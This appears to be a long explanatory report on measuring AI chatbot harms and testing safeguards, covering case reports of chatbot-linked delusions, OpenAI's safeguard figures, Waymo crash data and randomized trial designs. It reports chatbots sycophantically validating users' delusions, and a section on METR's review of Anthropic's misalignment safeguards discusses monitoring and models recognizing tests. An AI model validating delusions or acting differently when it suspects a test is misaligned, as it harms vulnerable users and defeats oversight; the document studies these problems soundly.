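Trends are also hard to interpret. In feedback that users submitted to Anthropic, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them, because different kinds of users may have started sending feedback. The overall rate would also rise if more people asked Claude for personal advice, even if its replies stayed the same,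 because the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

Logs provide much better evidence about cause when a company randomly assigns users to versions. During A/B tests of GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured how often the new models gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports wide error bars, because such replies are extremely rare and the tests were fairly small. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in only one of the changes it reported, an improvement in how GPT-5.1 Thinking handled emotional reliance. It kept measuring after launch to get more precise rates. A full launch provides far more conversations to study, but it removes the control group unless OpenAI keeps some users on the old model.

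### What 185 accounts of harm revealed

Case reports are most useful when nobody is yet measuring the harm, as with ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 accounts and someone else's, usually a relative's or partner's, in the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in about half of those. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. About 17% of all accounts mentioned losing a job, and four described a death by suicide.

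The clinicians could not examine anyone. Before resolving their disagreements, they agreed in only 71% of the accounts on whether delusions were present. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 52 mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, so in some cases the illness may have begun before they used the chatbot. The form for relatives and friends asked directly about isolation and listed harms to tick, so those harms probably appeared more often than they would have in unprompted accounts.

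Only 86 accounts include a start date for the harm, and those dates cluster between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention several possible reasons. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The number of people using chatbots was also growing. The update alone is a weak explanation for a six-month cluster because OpenAI withdrew it within days, although the version it restored was also too sycophantic.

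The survey's timing could have produced a similar cluster. Someone harmed in early 2024 could only have reported it more than a year later, and someone harmed in January 2026 had only a few weeks to report it before collection ended. Even if harm had occurred at a steady rate, reports would probably have peaked in mid-2025. Morrin and colleagues call their results a preliminary signal and say the findings don't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

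Detailed cases can still help a developer decide what to test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, so some must have been very long. A safety test that uses only short conversations could easily miss what happens in long ones.

A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

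### Reports without a count of users

ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the 185 accounts, which may only reflect its popularity. Suppose one chatbot has 800 million users and appears in 120 reports, while another has 20 million users and appears in 15. The second has far fewer reports but five times the rate, at 0.75 per million users compared with 0.15.

US regulators have the same problem with driverless cars, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 89 involved Waymo cars, 50 involved Cruise cars and 10 involved Zoox cars. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the published data can't show whether Zoox's cars crashed less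 often per mile or simply drove less.

A rate of harm among users requires a count of users. Researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. That is 0.07% of the patients, but it isn't the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. A case could appear in the notes only if staff learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down, and the notes could not show how many patients used chatbots without trouble.

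Publicity changes how many cases people report. Entries about potentially harmful chatbot use became more common in the Danish records over time. According to Neuroscience News, the researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase, but he also fears that many more cases went undetected. Both are plausible. Suppose a chatbot is linked to 2,000 crises every month and one in 500 gets reported. If a newspaper investigation raises that to one in 50, reports will rise from 4 a month to 40 even though the number of crises hasn't changed.

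Social media posts have a similar weakness. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment and mental health support started rising soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers calculate that their monitoring method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

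That would have been a valuable early warning, though they tested the method already knowing what it should find. The posts can't show how many users were attached to ChatGPT, because people mostly post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming became less common over the same three years, and Dai and colleagues suggest this was because using ChatGPT for programming had become routine.

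### What OpenAI's logs added to a trial

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed usage logs alongside the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab said the log study covered nearly 40 million interactions, but the paper reports about 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations, because the researchers checked each conversation for several emotional cues. They also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey in ChatGPT.

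The logs were useful for finding unusual users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Most of them rarely or never showed any given emotional cue, but the top tenth showed it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. The 981-person trial could have included only a handful of people like them.

A classifier is also more likely to flag heavy users by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends ten messages a week then has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends a thousand has a 1% chance. Phang and colleagues recognized a similar bias in long conversations and ran an additional analysis to adjust for it.

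The two studies had different results for voice. In an early sample of 398,707 logged conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned voice or text at random, voice did not clearly make conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial's assigned topics may have hidden a real effect, but the large gap in the logs is poor evidence that voice itself makes people more emotional.

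| Question | Logs and survey | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who has emotional conversations? | Mostly a small group, even among heavy users | Too few very heavy users to study well |
| Does voice make conversations more emotional? | Strong association, but users chose voice | No clear effect |
| Does longer use harm wellbeing? | Life events could explain any link | Also uncertain, because chance did not set the length of use |
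| Are users worse off than they would be without AI? | No data on people without AI | No group without AI |

OpenAI did not randomly assign voice mode to its ordinary users. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part. That is a good reason to recruit volunteers, even if they are not typical users.

### Waymo's crash record

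The best observational evidence that an AI system is safer than the alternative comes from driverless cars. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of its crashes through June, covering more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

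| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo knows exactly how far its cars have driven, and US rules require it to report every crash that involves an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. The safety institute's study, which covered about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Its staff had to judge which minor crashes belonged in the second group, so the injury figure is probably more reliable.

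The difference is also so large that the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to account for all of it. Part of that rate is an estimate, because Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Waymo's rate varies little between areas, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts that benchmark for where its cars drive within each area but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If Waymo's cars do a smaller share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison overstates the benefit.

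The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in older cars. That suits a comparison with current traffic, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different benchmark, and Waymo says no public data would support one. Waymo's newer cars don't seem to explain much of the gap between it and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

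The figures also leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. It also combines data from all its software versions, so a recent update that made the cars more dangerous might barely change the total.

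Finally, crashes per mile can overstate the safety gain per journey, because robotaxis may also travel empty between passengers. If a robotaxi drove two miles for every mile of human driving it replaced, injury crashes would fall by 64% instead of 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

### When to act without a trial

A city can let Waymo's cars keep driving on roads like those in the data without first running a randomized trial. The miles and crashes are well recorded, and no known bias comes close to explaining the difference in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers. Chatbot logs rarely meet that standard. In the invented population at the start, heavy users of a harmless chatbot came to harm at 2.2 times the rate of light users, so a ratio of that size should prompt further study before anyone concludes that the product is dangerous.

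Sometimes the output itself is the problem. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking their medication, or agrees that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, its developer should fix the behavior without waiting to learn how many users had a crisis as a result.

Weaker evidence is enough to justify a response that takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm. Healthcare in Europe reports that Østergaard considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia, and thinks clinicians should discuss chatbot use with their patients. The discussion takes a few minutes, and little is lost if the risk turns out to be small. Aarhus University reports that he has also called for central regulation. Depending on the rules, regulation could impose much larger burdens, including on people whom chatbots help, and 38 cases provide little basis for weighing those burdens against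 the benefits.

Suppose a restriction would prevent 100 crises a year if a chatbot is causing them, but would cause 10 by taking support away from lonely people. The restriction can be expected to do more good than harm if there is more than a 10% chance that the chatbot is causing the crises, and convincing case reports might justify that much suspicion. If the restriction would cause 60 crises instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed 60%. Case reports alone can't support that much confidence, so a regulator would have good reason to test the restriction on a randomly chosen group first.

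## Safety measures launched to everyone, and how to randomize them

To show that a safety measure works, developers usually launch it to every user it applies to, then report how the AI's replies have changed.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a ChatGPT update had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

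| Subject | Fall in poor replies, real traffic | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings | Replies meeting the standard, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The replies very probably improved by OpenAI's standards, since all three methods showed an improvement, though its size varied. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. Some of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with the GPT-5 version of August 15, 2025.

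OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the guides. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

The 65% to 80% range comes from comparing real traffic before and after the update, and OpenAI doesn't mention a control group. If people sent fewer difficult messages in October than in August, poor replies would have become rarer even with no change in the model.

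These figures, like the results of OpenAI's A/B tests, measure ChatGPT's responses, but not their effect on users. Someone in crisis who gets a hotline number may call it, ignore it or move to another chatbot. To find out whether the update helped users, OpenAI would have had to follow up with people who used each version.

### Safeguards that arrive together

Besides changing the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break. It introduced the reminders on August 4, 2025, the same month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and added parental controls in September. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in poor replies about suicide to "additional safeguards and the improved model."

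Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 users had a chat lasting over three hours in July, and 30 did in October. The reminders could have caused the whole fall, or the new model could have. The model could even have lowered the figure by 15 while the reminders, by irritating people, raised it by 5. All of these explanations fit the data, and more traffic wouldn't show which is right.

The reminder asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Counting clicks would show whether people liked the message, but not whether they went to bed earlier.

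The evidence on parental controls is similar. In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures on how teenagers were doing. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) ran behavioural tests with a simulated teenager's account, and its *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* describes weaknesses that include delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, examined how well the controls moderate the chatbot. Such tests are good at finding faults in a product, but they can't show whether it makes real teenagers less lonely. Their results also go out of date quickly. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that FOSI ran its test in November 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt the product for teenagers.

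That newer product also bundles several changes, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026): stronger protections, features for healthy use and additional parental controls. OpenAI applies them automatically to anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the family media organization Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky ask how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could answer those questions with counts and audits, but it would need a control group to find out whether the changes make teenagers safer.

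No major AI laboratory appears to have published a randomized test of whether a safeguard leaves live users better off. This is more certain for OpenAI than for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Character.AI, and any of them may have run such tests privately. OpenAI's published A/B tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 graded the models' replies rather than users' wellbeing. Its four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab tracked people's wellbeing but randomized the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, not a safeguard.

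### What METR could not establish about Anthropic's safeguards

Developers also need safeguards against their own AI systems, which increasingly work inside the company with little supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because safeguards would probably stop such a model. These safeguards include automated monitoring of how staff use the models, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which limit what an AI agent can reach.

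Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

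A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one with or without monitoring, so a clean record, with no unmonitored group for comparison, is little evidence that the monitoring works.

Better access helped only partly. METR later received extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might still disagree if they saw all of it. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already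 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Experiments could fill some of these gaps. To test its monitoring, Anthropic could plant violations at random in its agents' ordinary work without telling the reviewers where. If the monitors caught all 300 planted violations, the rule of three would put the miss rate for violations of that kind at 1% or less. A capable model trying to avoid detection might commit subtler violations, so the result would depend on how inventive the people planting the violations were.

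Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Researchers could randomly add or remove clues that a scenario is a test and compare the model's behavior. If the model behaves worse without the clues, its good results in other tests are weaker evidence of safety. If it behaves the same, that is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have noticed clues that nobody thought to remove.

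This kind of experiment would not settle whether a model has a hidden flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. Every copy of the model would have the flaw, and those circumstances might not arise in either group during the test.

### Drawing lots for a phased launch

Safeguards for users are easier to randomize, particularly when a company can't launch them to everyone at once. For example, when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. Because a small team can review a limited number of cases, a company starting such a service might have to expand it in stages.

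The company would first write down one main outcome, such as teenagers' answers to a wellbeing survey, and how it will analyse the results. It would then group accounts that affect one another, such as those of siblings or pupils at the same school, and randomly assign the groups to four equal waves, a week apart. Each week, it would ask users who have the service and users still waiting the same questions. The comparison would last three weeks, and the average user would wait a week and a half. Teenagers whom the company already knows to be at high risk should get the service immediately and be left out of the analysis.

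Three weeks is long enough to learn whether parents receive the alerts and talk to their children, but too short to detect a slow effect on mental health. Longer gaps between waves would make some families wait longer for the alerts.

OpenAI launches some safeguards in stages without randomizing who gets them first. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is under 18. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026 and planned to add the European Union some weeks later because of regional requirements. European teenagers make a poor control group for American ones because their school holidays, laws and languages differ. Randomizing accounts within each country would have avoided that problem.

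### Keeping a few users on the old version

A company that can launch everywhere at once can still keep a small holdback group. When Twitter introduced a timeline ranked by an algorithm in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. In 2021, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used that group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how ranking affected the reach of political posts. In six of the seven countries they examined, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

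A lasting holdback group can therefore answer questions that come up years after a launch. Twitter's was imperfect because people on the old timeline still saw posts that were popular partly because of everyone else's ranked timelines. It is a precedent for the method, but it withheld only a convenience, and nobody could justify withholding a useful safeguard for five years.

A holdback group for a safeguard should be small and have a fixed end date. After a week or a month, the company gives the safeguard to the holdback group too, unless the safeguard has proved useless or harmful.

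### Comparing versions and separating bundles

If leaving anyone without a protection seems unacceptable, the company can compare two versions of that protection. ChatGPT for Teens has a "Responsible Homework Reminder", which is meant to detect when a student is looking for a shortcut and offer step-by-step guidance instead. OpenAI could give this reminder to a random half of students and give the other half a stricter version that withholds the answer until they have tried the problem. Both groups would later take a test without AI, as the Turkish students did.

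Torney and Radesky ask how easily a student could get around the reminder, in the same chat or by logging out. The trial would account for this if OpenAI analysed all students by the version it assigned them, including those who got around the reminder.

A company can separate the effects of bundled changes by randomizing each change independently. If the bundle is a new model and a break reminder, this produces four groups.

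| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% of users | 25% of users |
| New model | 25% of users | 25% of users |

To measure the reminder's effect, the company compares everyone who got it with everyone who didn't. Both halves contain the same mix of models, so the model can't explain the difference. The company can also measure the model's effect with the same users, so answering both questions takes no more people than answering one. Finding out whether the reminder works better with the new model takes about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

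If the old model gives dangerous replies, the company should move everyone to the new one and randomize only the reminder.

### Encouraging people to switch a safeguard on

When a safeguard is optional, a company can randomize who is invited to use it. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. A company could send a random half of parents a short guide to linking their account with their child's. The other parents could still link accounts, so nobody would lose access. The same design would suit a feature OpenAI announced in February 2026 that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user might need support.

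The drawback is that encouragement changes only some families' behavior, which dilutes the measured effect. Suppose 4% of teenagers would have some serious problem in a year, and linking accounts halves the risk. If researchers could randomly assign families to link accounts, a trial would need about 1,100 families in each group. If the guide instead raises linking from 5% to 15%, the rates in the two groups differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and the trial needs about 143,000 families in each. Hands-on help that raised linking to 45% would reduce that to about 8,300.

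The result would apply to families who linked accounts because of the guide. These families may have less to worry about than those who had already linked accounts or never will. The guide might also prompt parents to talk to their children about AI, and the researchers could then mistake the benefit of these conversations for a benefit of the controls.

### What a control group costs

In the earlier example, a measure meant to prevent a fifth of cases of possible psychosis or mania is tested on two groups of 504,000 users. If it works as intended, giving it to the control group without delay would have prevented about 71 of that group's 353 cases a week. A case here means someone whose messages contain warning signs, who may or may not come to harm.

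One week is enough if the measure works immediately, whereas a four-week trial would allow about 282 preventable cases. The company could reduce that number by withholding the measure from 280,000 users and comparing them with everyone else, which would allow about 39 preventable cases a week.

These figures apply only if the measure works, which is what the trial would test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the measure prevents a fifth of cases, a 30% chance that it does nothing and a 10% chance that it causes a fifth more, perhaps because people find the new replies cold and stop asking for help. Withholding it from 504,000 people would then lead to about 35 extra expected cases a week, half the 71 if it were certain to work. Medical researchers use the term equipoise for real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and generally require it before assigning patients by chance.

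The potential benefit is much larger, because the result affects every user. Among 900 million users, 0.07% is 630,000 people a week, and a measure that prevented a fifth of cases would spare 126,000 of them. A company that mistakenly believes in a useless measure has little reason to look for a better one. Suppose that exposing such a mistake through the trial gives the company a 1% chance of finding a replacement that effective a week sooner. If the chance that the original measure is useless or harmful is 40%, the trial would prevent an expected 504 cases.

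Those sums don't settle the ethical question, because the people who go without the measure bear the risk, while mostly other people benefit. Useful data would not comfort the parents of someone in the control group who had a breakdown. The best reply is that nobody had the measure the week before, everyone had the same chance of getting it, and nobody knew it would help. This reply is persuasive when doubt about the measure is real and the delay is short. It weakens with every week of results in the measure's favour, so the trial needs rules for stopping early.

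### Stopping rules and outside oversight

An independent committee, not the product team, should review the results as they arrive, and it has to avoid reacting to chance. If the measure does nothing and the committee checks five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a significant difference at least once. A common solution is to stop early only if the gap between the groups exceeds three standard errors. In the trial of two groups of 504,000, that rule would require about 53 more cases in the control group than in the treated group when half of the expected cases had occurred.

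The committee can require less evidence for stopping if the measure appears to cause harm. It should also review each death or hospital admission it learns about, since a single case can reveal a fault that comparing totals would miss.

METR's work with Anthropic shows why the terms of such oversight matter. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It made no redactions, but it could have blocked an unfavourable review entirely. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. A trial committee could work under similar terms without revealing trade secrets, but it would also need the power to stop the trial. If the company registered the trial publicly before it began, people would know to ask for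 the result.

Users should also have a say. Inviting them to join a research panel is more defensible than relying on a clause in the terms of service, especially for a trial that involves people in distress.

### When withholding is wrong

If a company has good reason to think a particular teenager is about to attempt suicide, it must not randomize whether to alert the parents. It could still randomize what goes with the alert, such as advice on how to start the conversation. The same applies to any measure that responds to an immediate danger the company has already detected.

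A company also should not withhold a fix for an obvious fault, such as a chatbot that engages in sexual roleplay with children. And it must keep its promises. A parent who sets quiet hours, when ChatGPT should be unavailable, has a right to expect them to work.

Withholding a filter against catastrophic misuse would be wrong, because one user without it could do irreparable damage. Developers can instead run a new filter in shadow mode, with existing protections still in place, to see how many harmless requests it would block.

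Break reminders, homework prompts and invitations to name a trusted contact are much better candidates for a trial. Their benefits are uncertain, a short delay is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a badly designed version could annoy people into ignoring later warnings.

### Who could require or pay for the tests

For a company that already has A/B testing software, most of the cost of a randomized trial is in following up with participants. Paying 10,000 people in each of two groups $10 to answer a survey costs $200,000, which is small for a leading laboratory. A bigger obstacle than money is that the company bears the legal risk of an unwelcome result, while much of the benefit goes to others.

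Regulators or courts could require a company that phases in a mandatory safeguard to randomize who gets it first. According to OpenAI, a California court has combined a number of mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. If those cases end in an order or settlement that requires new safeguards, it could also specify how to test them. Lawmakers could reduce the legal deterrent to running trials by barring plaintiffs from citing a company's decision to run a registered trial as evidence of wrongdoing. Companies would remain fully liable for ignoring the results.

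Public health agencies are well suited to fund these trials because they already support trials of suicide prevention. AI laboratories could also pay into a common fund, as long as the fund's managers chose which outcomes to measure and had the right to publish the results. Anthropic's $200 million research fund shows that the money exists, though that fund's priorities are economic.

Outside groups can run some trials without a lab's permission, for example by using a browser extension like the one Elangovan and colleagues built. An education ministry could randomly choose which schools are first to hold an evening session helping parents link accounts. But only OpenAI can vary how ChatGPT itself replies to someone in crisis.
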